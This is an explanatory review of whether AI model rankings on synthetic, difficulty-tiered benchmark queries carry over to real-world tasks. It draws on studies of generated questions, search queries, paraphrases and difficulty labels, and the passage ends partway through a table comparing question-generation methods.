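# Do model rankings on synthetic, difficulty-tiered benchmark queries carry over to real-world tasks?

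## What it means for a benchmark ranking to carry over

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each model gets a score, and the scores in order make a ranking. Researchers use rankings to follow progress, and organisations use them to choose a model. In many benchmarks, a language model or a program wrote the questions for the test, and the designers then sorted them into easy, medium and hard. A team that picks the top model from such a test assumes that it would also come top on the team's own work.

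Suppose a library wants software to file documents by subject but has few staff, a small computing budget and little labelled text to test on. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a benchmark built for this kind of buyer. It holds 62,899 documents, which language models wrote to fit Library of Congress subject classes and genres. The best model scored 0.89 at naming the subject, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The library needs to know whether that model would also be the best at filing its own documents.

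Bommarito compared SHELF with two collections that people had written and catalogued: passages from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly older books, and university catalogue records from a benchmark called LCSHBench. Model rankings carried over much better than scores. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on SHELF documents scored 0.88 on other SHELF documents, but 0.41 on the catalogue records and 0.32 on the Gutenberg passages. Across 24 models, Spearman's rho (1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation) between SHELF and Gutenberg was 0.87. Between SHELF and the catalogue records it was 0.77, though with so few models this second figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.43 to 0.96. A library could probably have used SHELF to draw up a shortlist of models, but a forecast of its error rate based on SHELF scores would have been badly wrong.

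A *synthetic query* is a test question or task produced by a language model, a program or a controlled rewrite rather than taken directly from a user, and the *generator* is whatever produced it. A *real-world task* is a request, record or piece of work that arose outside the benchmark. *Ranking transfer* is the degree to which models keep the same order from one set of tasks to another, and the *reference ranking* is the real-world order used to check it. A *difficulty tier* is a group of queries with the same difficulty label. *AIDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, sets its tiers by the number of key steps an expert would take: up to six for easy, seven to twelve for medium, and thirteen or more for hard. About half its tasks are in the medium tier, a share that may not match the mix of difficulty in real work.

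### What counts as real

Most benchmarks have no reference ranking. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, about 41% used constructed tasks at least in part, and 31% included items that a language model had generated. Many fell between real and constructed, such as one that ran real people's shopping requests on a mock website. Only 31% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. Psychologists call a test's relevance to real settings *ecological validity* and how well it forecasts later performance *predictive validity*.

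Studies that have a real-world reference can mean quite different things by "real", including the words users type. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated questions with ones collected in a survey before the system went live. Survey respondents wrote short, direct queries, often about class schedules or exam deadlines, and nearly half of their queries needed live data or a refusal. The generated questions came from the documents, so all of them had answers there.

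It can also mean tasks that researchers wrote around real records, as in SHELF's two outside collections. In *Toward Sustainable AI Deployment* (2026), 33 of the 520 supply-chain tasks use real retail data from a forecasting competition. Every model scored about 0.03 lower on those 33, but the ranking was identical, and the gap between Sonnet and DeepSeek was almost the same (0.230 on real data, 0.227 on synthetic). This is nearly ideal ranking transfer. But 33 cases from a single category are very few, as the paper acknowledges, and real sales figures don't make the wording of the tasks realistic.

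Another reference is live use, meaning whether people keep the answer, finish the job or come back. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Meta as saying that it relies on what users of its assistant report and on their revealed preferences, because public leaderboards lean towards uses that are "often not actually what any normal person does in your product". Buyers care most about live use, but outsiders rarely see the data. The data are also hard to interpret, since people return to a product for its price and interface as well as its model.

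A benchmark ranking can agree with one of these references but not the others. For example, a model could rank first on a test that uses real sales records and still misread a store manager's half-sentence question about them.

### Why generate test questions at all

Synthetic benchmarks are attractive because they need no manual labelling and are easy to scale. The specification used to generate each document also supplies its label, so no cataloguer has to read the document afterwards. But no cataloguer has read a sample of SHELF, so nobody knows how often an expert would agree with its labels.

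Control over content is a less obvious advantage of synthetic benchmarks, but perhaps the better one. In a real catalogue, subject and genre are correlated, so a model can get the subject right by recognizing the style. SHELF draws the two independently, so it includes unusual combinations such as professional sermons about networks and biotechnology. This makes it easier to test recognition of subject and style separately than it would be with any natural collection.

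Fresh items matter because a model may have seen an old public test during training. A generator can write a new batch after any model's training cutoff. Bommarito claims that documents written after the cutoff rule out direct overlap with the training data but still carry any habits of the model that wrote them.

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) gives evidence that model rankings on synthetic questions may not carry over to human-written ones. The study used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two carefully human-written reading-comprehension datasets, CondaQA on negation and DROP on quantities. Generation was inexpensive, and after extensive work on the prompts, 73% of the negation questions and 89% of the quantity questions met the original guidelines. Researchers who compared small human-written and generated edits to the passages generally preferred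 the generated ones. However, the generated versions were easier for models, and model rankings differed between the two kinds of edits, especially when a model had to answer every variant of a passage correctly to get credit. Gill and colleagues attribute the preference for generated edits to their simplicity, which would also explain why they were a weaker test.

A model that generates a benchmark can also bias it in its own favour. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each to write texts for translation, then to mark all three models' translations. Each model ranked itself first on average across four languages that models handle poorly. Part of this comes from judges favouring their own work. When an independent metric scored the translations instead, Claude's self-preference fell from 0.55 to 0.09 of a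 place in the three-model ranking. GPT-4.1's fell only from 0.29 to 0.24, so most of its bias seems to have come from the texts it wrote. This seems to happen because a model that writes a language badly relies on a narrow set of phrases, which it then translates better than its rivals do. *Silencer* (2025) also reports self-bias in generated tests of maths reasoning and language understanding.

Generated tests can still be useful for ranking. Xu and colleagues think a frontier model can reliably rank open-source models when the differences in quality are large. Having many models write the test material is another sensible precaution. In one balanced part of SHELF, 15 models wrote the documents and none wrote more than about 9% of them, although a single model wrote nearly half of the full collection.

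### Why the order can hold when the scores fall

If a new test lowers every model's score by twelve points, the ranking stays the same. More generally, if model *i* leads model *j* by *g* points on the old test, and the two lose *d<sub>i</sub>* and *d<sub>j</sub>* points on the new one, then *i* stays ahead as long as *d<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>j</sub>* is smaller than *g*. A ten-point lead can therefore survive a much larger difference in losses than a one-point lead can.

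In SHELF, clues in the documents inflated every model's score by a similar amount, so the effect mostly cancelled out in the ranking. Within their first 200 words, 19% of SHELF's documents contain the name of their own subject class, compared with 6% of the Gutenberg passages. When Bommarito deleted all such label words, the models lost 3.4 points on average, but the rankings before and after the deletion correlated at 0.987.

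Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general account, which they borrow from the theory of psychological testing. A set of scores supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and each step away from the test needs its own:

- *Generalization* goes from the test items to more items of the same sort. It holds if the items are independent of the model, form a random sample and are numerous enough.
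- *Extrapolation* goes to other, related benchmarks. It needs performance to stay stable when the data, the problem and the metric change.
- *Conceptualization* goes to the task people have in mind, such as "image classification". It needs the problem, the data and the metric to capture what matters about that task.
- *Decision* goes from a score or rank to an action, and needs a rule that reflects what the user values, treats groups fairly and has no bad side effects.

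A failure at any step can invalidate the inference. A fresh synthetic benchmark is usually strong on the first step because its generator can supply any number of unseen items. Problems tend to start at the extrapolation step.

Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was central to image-recognition research in the 2010s. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set by following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept the same order. Other researchers tested 16 ImageNet models on different image-classification datasets and found that the rankings agreed almost perfectly. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet results cannot be used to predict error rates elsewhere, but that they support claims about rankings much better. However, this evidence comes largely from datasets assembled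 for research. Another study used six datasets from practical applications, including spotting leaf disease and identifying animals in camera-trap images. Newer model designs that did better on ImageNet brought little or no progress on four of these datasets and larger gains on the other two.

Their other example shows the opposite. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, and all of them did badly. When the organisers resampled the test data, the top model for school grades changed in more than half the resamples. The finding that no model predicted well was solid, but the order of the models was mostly noise. So rankings are more stable than scores only when the gaps between models are large compared with the noise and with the unequal effects of changing the test.

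Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, names the two readings. A benchmark used as a compass only has to show which model is better, while one used as a certificate has to show that a model is good enough. He calls the ImageNet result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". That seems right, because the rebuilt test was a new sample of the same kind of photograph, and moving from generated questions to users' own requests changes much more.

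### Unequal preparation for the test

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has done much of the work on this problem, thinks the main value of benchmarks is in ranking models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, because accuracy figures do not replicate from one dataset to the next but the order of models often does. He does not think rankings on the multi-task benchmarks now common for language models are as stable as rankings were in the ImageNet years. When a benchmark combines many varied tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders. Language models also train on huge, uncontrolled scrapes of the web, so some are far better prepared for a given test than others. Hardt compares this to choosing between a worse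 student who crammed for a test and a better one who did not.

Cramming is a source of unequal *d*. It raises a model's score on one test but does little for its score on the next. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to measure how much of the disagreement between benchmarks cramming explains. They ranked 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters twice on each of 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. The first ranking used the unmodified models. For the second, they first gave every model the same fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on that benchmark's own training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

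Before equal preparation, the models' rankings agreed poorly across benchmarks. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.52 across pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ordered about three in four pairs of models the same way on average. After equal preparation, the average tau rose to 0.76, or nearly nine in ten pairs of models, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even between the two maths benchmarks, which test the same skill, tau was only 0.55 before preparation and rose to 0.84 after it. For NQ-Open, a question-answering test that had looked like an outlier, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

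Zhang and colleagues have decent evidence that fine-tuning did not create the agreement by making all the models alike. They measured how well base models, which have no instruction training, predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. That order already matched the later benchmark rankings with an average tau of 0.78, so the models had a common order that unequal preparation had been hiding. The evidence is weaker for instruction-tuned models, the sort people mostly use, where the same check gave an average tau of only 0.51. The study also compares benchmarks only with one another, not with users' requests or live outcomes.

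A team that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data should want the second kind of ranking, which measures how well a model can perform after further training. That ranking is less useful to a team that will use a commercial model as it comes, and some providers make fine-tuning hard anyway. For that team, a model's preparation is part of the product, provided it was preparation for the kind of requests the team will send. A model that leads because it was trained on tidy, self-contained questions may lose that lead when users type three words and leave out the context. A team cannot tell from a single leaderboard score whether a model leads because of such training or because it is a better model.

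## How synthetic queries are made and how they differ from real requests

Three methods of making synthetic queries are common. A language model can write questions from documents, a program can build an invented world and derive data and questions from it, or a model can reword existing questions. In each case, the benchmark designer specifies some features of the queries and leaves the rest to the generator. Generated queries usually differ most from real ones in the unspecified features, such as how long a question is or how much background it includes.

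### Writing questions from documents

The designer gives a language model a page and a prompt, and the model writes a question and its answer. The designer then uses further model calls to screen out bad questions, and in careful projects a person checks a sample.

Getting acceptable questions from a model takes work. When Gill and colleagues recreated CondaQA and DROP, they first gave GPT-4 Turbo the instructions written for the original crowdworkers, and few of the resulting questions were valid. They then wrote prompts that split the task into steps. For a negation question, the model had to find what the passage negated, undo the negation, consider what followed from the change, and then write a question. Even so, only 37.5% of the questions in a small sample met the guidelines. Much of the later improvement came from generating eight questions per passage and keeping the first one to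 pass a series of filters. With the final DROP prompt, 100% of questions were valid in a trial sample of 16 but only 89% in a sample of 100, which is a good reason to distrust validity rates from small pilots.

With this method, the designer chooses the page that answers each question and can also fix the topic, the format or the type of answer. Length, vocabulary and tone mostly come from the generator, and prompting does not easily change them. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied search at the Danish national encyclopedia in *The Coverage Illusion*. They gave GPT-5.2 a full article, a style to write in and a set of real user queries to imitate, but the generated queries still averaged 21.5 words, against 7.0 for real ones. Some of the excess may come from the prompt, which required every query to make sense on its own, while real users of the encyclopedia type things like "Human anatomy".

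Generated queries can also contain knowledge that a real user would lack. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues looked for this in 77,004 generated queries on 100 topics (*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, 2026). For each topic, crowdworkers had earlier read a short story about someone's need and written the query they would type. In one story, a friend worries about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A typical crowdworker wrote "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", while a model wrote a query that mentioned prion disease and "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob".

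About a third of the queries generated with an ordinary prompt and no access to the documents contained at least one such term, which appeared in the relevant documents but not in the story or any human query. An instruction to avoid these terms cut the share to about a fifth. The automatic detection is rough, since annotators confirmed only 68% of the flagged terms even on a lenient reading. The terms also explained less than 2% of the variation in search scores, so they show that the simulated user is unrealistic but do little to explain why scores differ.

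Prompting a generator to imitate the style of real users can also make more of its queries faulty. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, tested nine prompt designs for Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace. Each query was generated from a list of what the shopper wanted, such as a make and a maximum price, and the list served as the answer key. Prompts that asked for noun phrases, fragments and other forms common in web searches produced the queries closest to the site's live traffic. But the shorter queries often left out words such as "under", which show that a number is a price limit, so the answer key included details that the query no longer expressed. Three language models reviewed 927 generated queries that every trained system had got wrong. They attributed the error to a faulty query in 38% to 42% of cases for the prompts with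 search-like forms, and in 28% for a prompt that varied only the shopper's personality.

*CASTLE* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem. One of its three prompt variants best matched the number and kind of attributes that real users mention, while another best matched how briefly they write. An automatically marked benchmark needs queries with a single right answer, which queries as vague as real ones often lack.

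### Building a world with known answers

The second method starts from the answers. Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it in *AvalancheBench* to test data agents, which are language models that run database queries and code to answer business questions. Real company data is rarely public, so they invented three companies and wrote 58 questions about them.

One of the companies sells sports clothing. Its specification file lists 20 products and five types of customer, such as anglers and martial artists, each with their own tastes. It schedules three problems over 24 months, including a cotton tank top that develops holes in the wash and a shipping delay that affects every product. A program computes the rating in each review from the product's base rating, the customer type's preference, any current problem and a little random noise. For half of the reviews, a language model receives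 the product, customer type, rating and month and writes a matching text. The other half are short generic comments with no information.

The agent gets the reviews and the sales tables but not the specification, which determines the correct answers. No column shows which product a review is about or what type of customer wrote it, so the agent must infer both from the text before it can work out which types of customer like which products.

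This lets the designer control cause and effect, which is very hard to do with natural data. At the second company, a travel agency, the style of an advertising photo has no direct effect on clicks, but the program pairs polished photos more often with popular subjects. The gap in clicks between polished and casual photos is 8.35% overall and 3.88% among photos of the same subject. With real advertising data, nobody could be sure that the subject explained the gap. Scientific simulators work similarly, using physical laws instead of the specification.

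The language model still supplies the wording of reviews and documents. Domain experts checked samples against the specification and tried to tell generated items from human-written ones, and the items were revised until the experts did little better than guessing. The experts did not have to confirm that the proportions in the invented world were realistic, on the reasoning that a good system should cope with any proportions. That standard is fair for judging a single system, but a ranking can depend on the proportions. At the third company, 16% of customer-support tickets point to the wrong document. If the real figure were 2%, an agent that is good at spotting wrong references would benefit much less from that skill. Kłeczek and colleagues also kept the databases small and well documented so that they could trace failures, though they acknowledge that large, unfamiliar databases are an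 important challenge in real companies.

The ranking changed even between the invented companies. Kłeczek and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and agent software. GPT 5.6 Sol running in CoCo, an agent from the data company Snowflake, came first overall and led on the clothing and travel tasks. On customer support it came fourth, with 0.787 of the available points, while Claude Sonnet 5 in the same software led with 0.861. Each score averages only three runs, so the smaller gaps mean little. Without a ranking from a real company to compare against, it is hard to know which of these rankings a buyer should trust.

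### Rewording existing questions

Rewording changes the original question the least. The designer takes a question with a known answer and asks a model for new versions with the same meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. It kept the answer options and their order the same, then tested 34 models.

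On average, models gave the same answer to every version of only 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, 28 models did worse and one did better. Yet Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the order was easy to preserve because the models' average accuracy ranged from 0.24, about what guessing would give, to 0.87. A buyer usually has to choose among models within a few points of each other, whose order would be much harder to preserve.

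The designer keeps the meaning and the answer fixed, and the rewording model supplies the style. In this case the prompt told the model to complete any sentence fragments, so the questions still read like exam questions and less like what real users write. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that automatic paraphrases may miss much of the variety in real language.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports much larger swings on a stricter measure. Phi-4, a small open model, scored 93.4% on GSM8K's school maths problems in their original wording. It got only 38.2% of them right under every rewording tested, but 99.2% right under at least one. Across eight models and three benchmarks, the higher a model's original score, the more its losses from rewording outweighed its gains. This is partly because a model that already gets 93% right has few wrong answers left to correct. Such an effect narrows the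 gaps between models but does not necessarily change their order.

### Generated and student questions at a university

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Filip Kucia and Barbara Gawlik show how a generator's defaults can affect a design decision. They studied MiNIonek, a chatbot for administrative questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so it searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the results.

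Kucia and Gawlik generated 1,851 synthetic questions with Google's Gemini Notebook on its default settings, as a team in a hurry might. For the real set, they asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies. After removing duplicates, they had 322 queries from 89 students.

The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' queries averaged 6.8. A typical generated question asked which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while a student wrote "Session end date?" Class schedules made up 27% of the students' queries and 8% of the generated ones, while the share about internships was over four times as large in the generated set.

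Two people who knew the faculty's website well looked for the page that would answer each student query. For 157 of the 322 queries (49%), there was no such page, because the query needed live data or personal details or was too vague. The other 165 queries led to 53 different pages and documents, and a quarter of those queries led to the academic calendar. The generated questions were spread much more evenly, across 165 sources.

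Kucia and Gawlik then compared three search set-ups, using the databases ChromaDB and Qdrant to run the searches. Dense search turns the query and the documents into lists of numbers and looks for similar meanings. Hybrid search adds BM25, a standard method that scores documents by the words they share with the query. Hit@5 is the share of queries for which the right page is among the first five results.

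| Method | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, students | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense search, ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense search, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid search, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
| Always the five most requested pages | 0.233 | 0.545 | – |

Hybrid search beat dense search in the same database by 4.7 points on the generated questions but trailed it by 1.8 points on the students' queries. Kucia and Gawlik write that the ranking inverts, but the scores of 0.527 and 0.545 correspond to 87 and 90 queries, and a difference of three queries could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that hybrid search lost its advantage and was still slower, with 1.7 times the waiting time of dense search in the same database and eight times that of the fastest set-up. They offer the plausible explanation that BM25 has plenty of words to match in a long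 question and very few in "Timetable?".

The size of the synthetic set does not explain the drop in scores. In 1,000 random draws of 165 generated questions, Hit@5 for hybrid search never fell below 0.824. On the students' queries, hybrid search and the ChromaDB set-up have the same scores to three decimals on all five reported measures. This would be quite a coincidence for two different systems, so the scores are worth checking.

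A bigger problem is that always returning the five most requested pages, whatever the question, scores 0.545 on the students' queries, as high as the best search set-up. The list's score is inflated because the list comes from the same queries it is scored on. Even so, if a search engine cannot beat a fixed list on a set of queries, that set is a poor way to compare search engines. The study gives good evidence that testing on generated questions overstated the value of hybrid search in this case, but only weak evidence about which set-up would serve students best.

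The students' queries also came from a survey rather than from use of the chatbot, and Kucia and Gawlik suspect that survey fatigue made them shorter than live queries would be. At Autotrader, by contrast, Ventirozos and colleagues found that queries people wrote for the study were longer than live ones, with an average of 14.3 words compared with 4.8. Generated queries averaged 17.6. Nearly half of the live queries had one or two words, compared with 0.4% of those written for the study. People who first read a description of a shopper wrote 15.0 words on average, while people who started from their own idea wrote 9.5. Queries that people write for researchers can therefore also differ greatly from live ones, and the instructions affect how much.

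### Generated and live queries at an encyclopedia

Hussain and Nielbo compared 1,000 real queries from production logs with three synthetic sets of the same size. The first set was the raw output of GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the other two by rewriting each raw query, once as a short string of keywords and once as a natural question.

They tested several ways of searching the encyclopedia's roughly 240,000 articles, including hybrid search and HyDE, in which a language model first writes an imaginary answer and the system looks for passages that resemble it. HyDE takes 96 seconds per answer, compared with 37 for hybrid search, but it finds documents more often. On real queries, HyDE returned at least one document 86.4% of the time and hybrid search 72.2%, a gap of 14.2 points. On the keyword rewrites the gap was 32.9 points, which makes HyDE look much more necessary than it does on real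 queries.

Hussain and Nielbo also built a cascade, which starts with hybrid search and uses a language model only if that search finds nothing. The table compares it with using HyDE for every query. An automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a query that retrieved no documents got a 1 because the encyclopedia then gives no answer.

| Query set | Mean words | Cascade | HyDE for every query |
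|---|---|---|---|
| Real queries | 7.0 | 4.084 | 3.944 |
| Raw generated queries | 21.5 | 4.559 | 4.607 |
| Keyword rewrites | 6.5 | 4.471 | 4.610 |
| Conversational rewrites | 14.4 | 4.620 | 4.610 |

The cascade was better on real queries, but a team that tested on the raw queries or the keyword rewrites would have chosen HyDE. The keyword rewrites were the most misleading of the three sets, even though they match real queries almost exactly in length. The conversational rewrites are twice as long as real queries but produced the correct order, by a margin of only 0.010. Vocabulary probably matters more than length here. A keyword rewrite such as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" combines several descriptive terms, while a real user tends to name only the topic. Checking a synthetic set's realism by its average query length could therefore be badly misleading.

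The paper's headline claim is less convincing. Hussain and Nielbo write that synthetic queries suggest that a language model is needed in over 90% of searches, when the true figure for real queries is 27.8%. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing. By Hussain and Nielbo's own counts, the same share for the synthetic sets is between about 21% and 38%. The 90% seems to come instead from how often HyDE found something. The reversal in the table does not depend on this claim.

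### Valid questions that are too easy

Comparing the generated and crowdsourced versions of CondaQA and DROP isolates the effect of having a model write the questions instead of a person. Crowdworkers wrote the originals for a test, so neither version contains real user requests.

The generated questions did at least as well as the human-written ones on validity. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-technology researchers to judge samples of both. The researchers accepted 64.5% of the generated negation questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones. For the quantity questions, they accepted 81.2% and 78.1%, respectively.

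The findings on difficulty were different, as the table shows for five models. For CondaQA, a model gets credit only if it answers a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. The DROP score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
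| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, the generated questions raised scores by about 21 points on average and did not change the ranking of the five models. On CondaQA, Llama went from first to last. The three OpenAI models gained on questions that an OpenAI model had written and the other two lost, possibly because generated questions are easier for models related to the generator.

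The CondaQA reversal rests on only about 44 groups of passages, so one group is worth more than two points. Llama's first place also depended on how the passages were presented. On the full human-written development set, it beat o3-mini by 48.5 to 45.9 when the model saw all four passages in one chat, but lost by 36.2 to 40.3 when each passage had its own chat. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests cannot yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Their CondaQA results support that caution, but their DROP results count against it. Bommarito also cites work by Majurski and Matuszek in which benchmarks grounded in real documents reproduced the rankings of human-curated ones.

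The human-written negation questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18, whereas in search the human queries are the shorter ones. Crowdworkers trying to write a hard question use more words than people looking for a timetable. Across the university, Autotrader, encyclopedia and CondaQA studies, average length ranged from about 16 to 22 words for generated queries (excluding the encyclopedia rewrites) and from 5 to 27 for human ones.

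### When a difference changes the order

As with unequal losses, a difference between query sets changes the ranking only if it helps some models more than others, and by enough to overcome the gap between their scores. A model's *boost* is the amount by which its synthetic score exceeds its real score.

With the human-written DROP questions standing in for real ones, GPT-4o's boost was 23.1 points and o3-mini's was 16.6. That 6.5-point difference cut o3-mini's lead from 12.6 points to 6.1, but o3-mini stayed ahead. At the university, hybrid search got a boost of 36.9 points and dense search in the same database got 30.4. The difference was again 6.5 points, but dense search had led by only 1.8 points on the students' queries, so hybrid search moved ahead.

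In the encyclopedia results, HyDE's average score rose by 0.67 from the real queries to the keyword rewrites, while the cascade's rose by only 0.39, so the cascade went from leading by 0.14 to trailing by 0.14. The reason may be that fewer of the rewrites directly matched an article's name. When a user types the name, matching the words finds the article, but HyDE's imaginary answer can steer the search towards neighbouring articles. Among the real queries for which hybrid search found something, HyDE gave a worse answer for 21.2%, by 2.0 points on average, and a better one for 19.3%, by 1.3 points. With fewer direct matches in the rewrites, HyDE had less scope to worsen results and more to improve them.

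A designer therefore needs to know which features of a query the competing systems handle differently in order to predict a reversal. Keyword search and dense search, for example, handle exact wording differently. Coding agents may differ in how they handle missing detail, which matters because real requests for code can contain very little. Average query length is easy to measure, but it helps only to the extent that it correlates with such a feature.

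## How queries are assigned a difficulty, and whether the labels hold

A difficulty label predicts how often models will get a query wrong. Benchmark designers set these labels in four main ways:

- *Construction*: the designer asks the generator for a query with more steps, say, or with vaguer wording.
- *Human rating*: experts, or whoever wrote the query, judge how hard it is.
- *Model failure*: the designer runs a panel of models and counts how many fail.
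- *Item response theory* (IRT): a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every query and the ability of every model together.

Difficulty labels based on how a query was constructed or on human ratings are set before any model answers the queries, so researchers can check them against model results. The other two methods derive labels from model results, so those labels automatically match the results they came from. To check them fairly, researchers have to use models that weren't used to set the labels.

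### Labels set by construction

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, sorted 406 expert-written questions about Indian financial regulation by the number of reasoning steps they require. Easy questions need one fact from a passage, medium ones need several clauses or a calculation, and hard ones span several regulations or need complex arithmetic. The labels predicted actual difficulty for only three of the twelve models tested.

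There are a few possible reasons why accuracy did not fall steadily. Overall accuracy was already between 75% and 90%, which left limited room for it to fall. With only 64 hard questions, chance alone could easily move a model's score on that tier by four or five points. The marking may also matter, because one of Pall's scoring rules matched answers against a reference text, so a model could lose the mark for writing "19,000 crore" instead of "Rs. 19,000 crore". For one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a language-model judge accepted 93.9% of the answers that this rule had rejected. Formatting errors can happen however many steps a question has, so they would weaken the link between steps and scores.

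Changing only the wording of a task gives a cleaner comparison between difficulty tiers. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models judge tool calls, the requests an AI agent sends to other software. They generated workplace requests with known correct calls and made the wording more ambiguous with each tier. The task and the correct calls stayed the same, so any difference between tiers has to come from the wording.

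Even so, many rewrites did not have the intended effect. A check confirmed the step from medium to hard for 93.9% of records but was unanimous about the step from easy to medium for only 58.1%. Verma and colleagues say that in the remaining cases the medium version is closer to a paraphrase than to a harder request, and they base their main conclusions about difficulty on the step from medium to hard. The judges' average agreement with the correct marks still fell at every tier, so average scores can fall steadily even when a large share of queries are mislabelled.

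### Requested difficulty and measured depth

Generators often label a task's difficulty as they write it. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested difficulty labels on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer and uses the output to choose the next one. Good difficulty labels should correlate strongly and negatively with success rate. In three synthetic datasets, the correlation was only −0.07 to −0.11. It was about zero for TerminalWorld, whose tasks come from recordings of real terminal sessions, so basing tasks on real sessions does not guarantee good labels. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, where people wrote the tasks and rated their difficulty, the correlation was −0.46.

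Noise may explain part of this difference. The Terminal-Bench pass rates are averaged over 15 leaderboard submissions, while two of the synthetic datasets have pass rates from only one model each. Noisy pass rates weaken any correlation. But noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the tasks also turned out to be less demanding than they looked.

Huang and colleagues separate a task's *work*, the number of operations it needs, from its *depth*, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. Renaming 200 files is a lot of work, but an agent can do it with one script in one turn. Repairing a server is deep if each repair exposes an error that nobody could have predicted.

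The study measured depth by telling agents they had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, and recording the smallest limit at which either of two models succeeded. Of the 296 synthetic tasks that the main model could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. In two of the four synthetic datasets, nearly nine in ten needed only one, so the agent could issue every command without reading any output. The paper introducing TMax, one of these two datasets, had reported an average of 16.3 turns, but that figure reflects how many turns models tend to take when they have no limit.

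Depth predicted failure better. On 105 solved tasks from Terminal-Bench and TerminalWorld, its rank correlation with other models' pass rates was −0.31 after controlling for work. The number of turns an agent took without a limit did not improve the prediction once depth was known. Depth also had a correlation of 0.55 with the Terminal-Bench authors' difficulty ratings. But tasks were clearly harder than the rest only when both depth and work were high.

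This is decent but limited evidence for depth as a measure of difficulty. Huang and colleagues tested depth against pass rates on the two human-curated sets and on 52 solved tasks from a new set of their own, but not on the synthetic datasets whose labels had failed. Depth also depends on running models. If a model fails by bad luck at a sufficient limit, the task looks deeper than it is, and tasks where such failures are common may be harder for other models too. That could produce a correlation unrelated to depth. But when Huang and colleagues kept only the tasks that the main model had solved in both of its unlimited runs, the correlation on the human-curated sets strengthened to −0.43. The method still can't assign a depth to tasks that the main model cannot solve, which include many of the hardest ones.

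### Sets where scores fall at every tier

Some labels hold up much better. *GRADS* (Yang, Tao et al., 2026) describes a generator that builds questions from real records: GitHub issue discussions, particle-physics notes and security test logs. The generator links claims from the records into a graph, counting a link only if the later claim can't be derived without the earlier one. The longest chain of these links sets the question's tier: up to three links is easy, four or five is medium, and eight or more is hard. Leaving out chains of six or seven makes the medium and hard tiers easier to tell apart.

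The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's scores on questions that GRADS and three other methods generated from the GitHub records. Each score is an average over 20 questions.

| Generation method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADS | 0.778 | 0.722 | 0.522 |
| TaskCraft, which extends simple tasks | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| WebShaper, which expands formal task descriptions | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.654 |
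| Claude Code, prompted for a difficulty | 0.661 | 0.540 | 0.576 |

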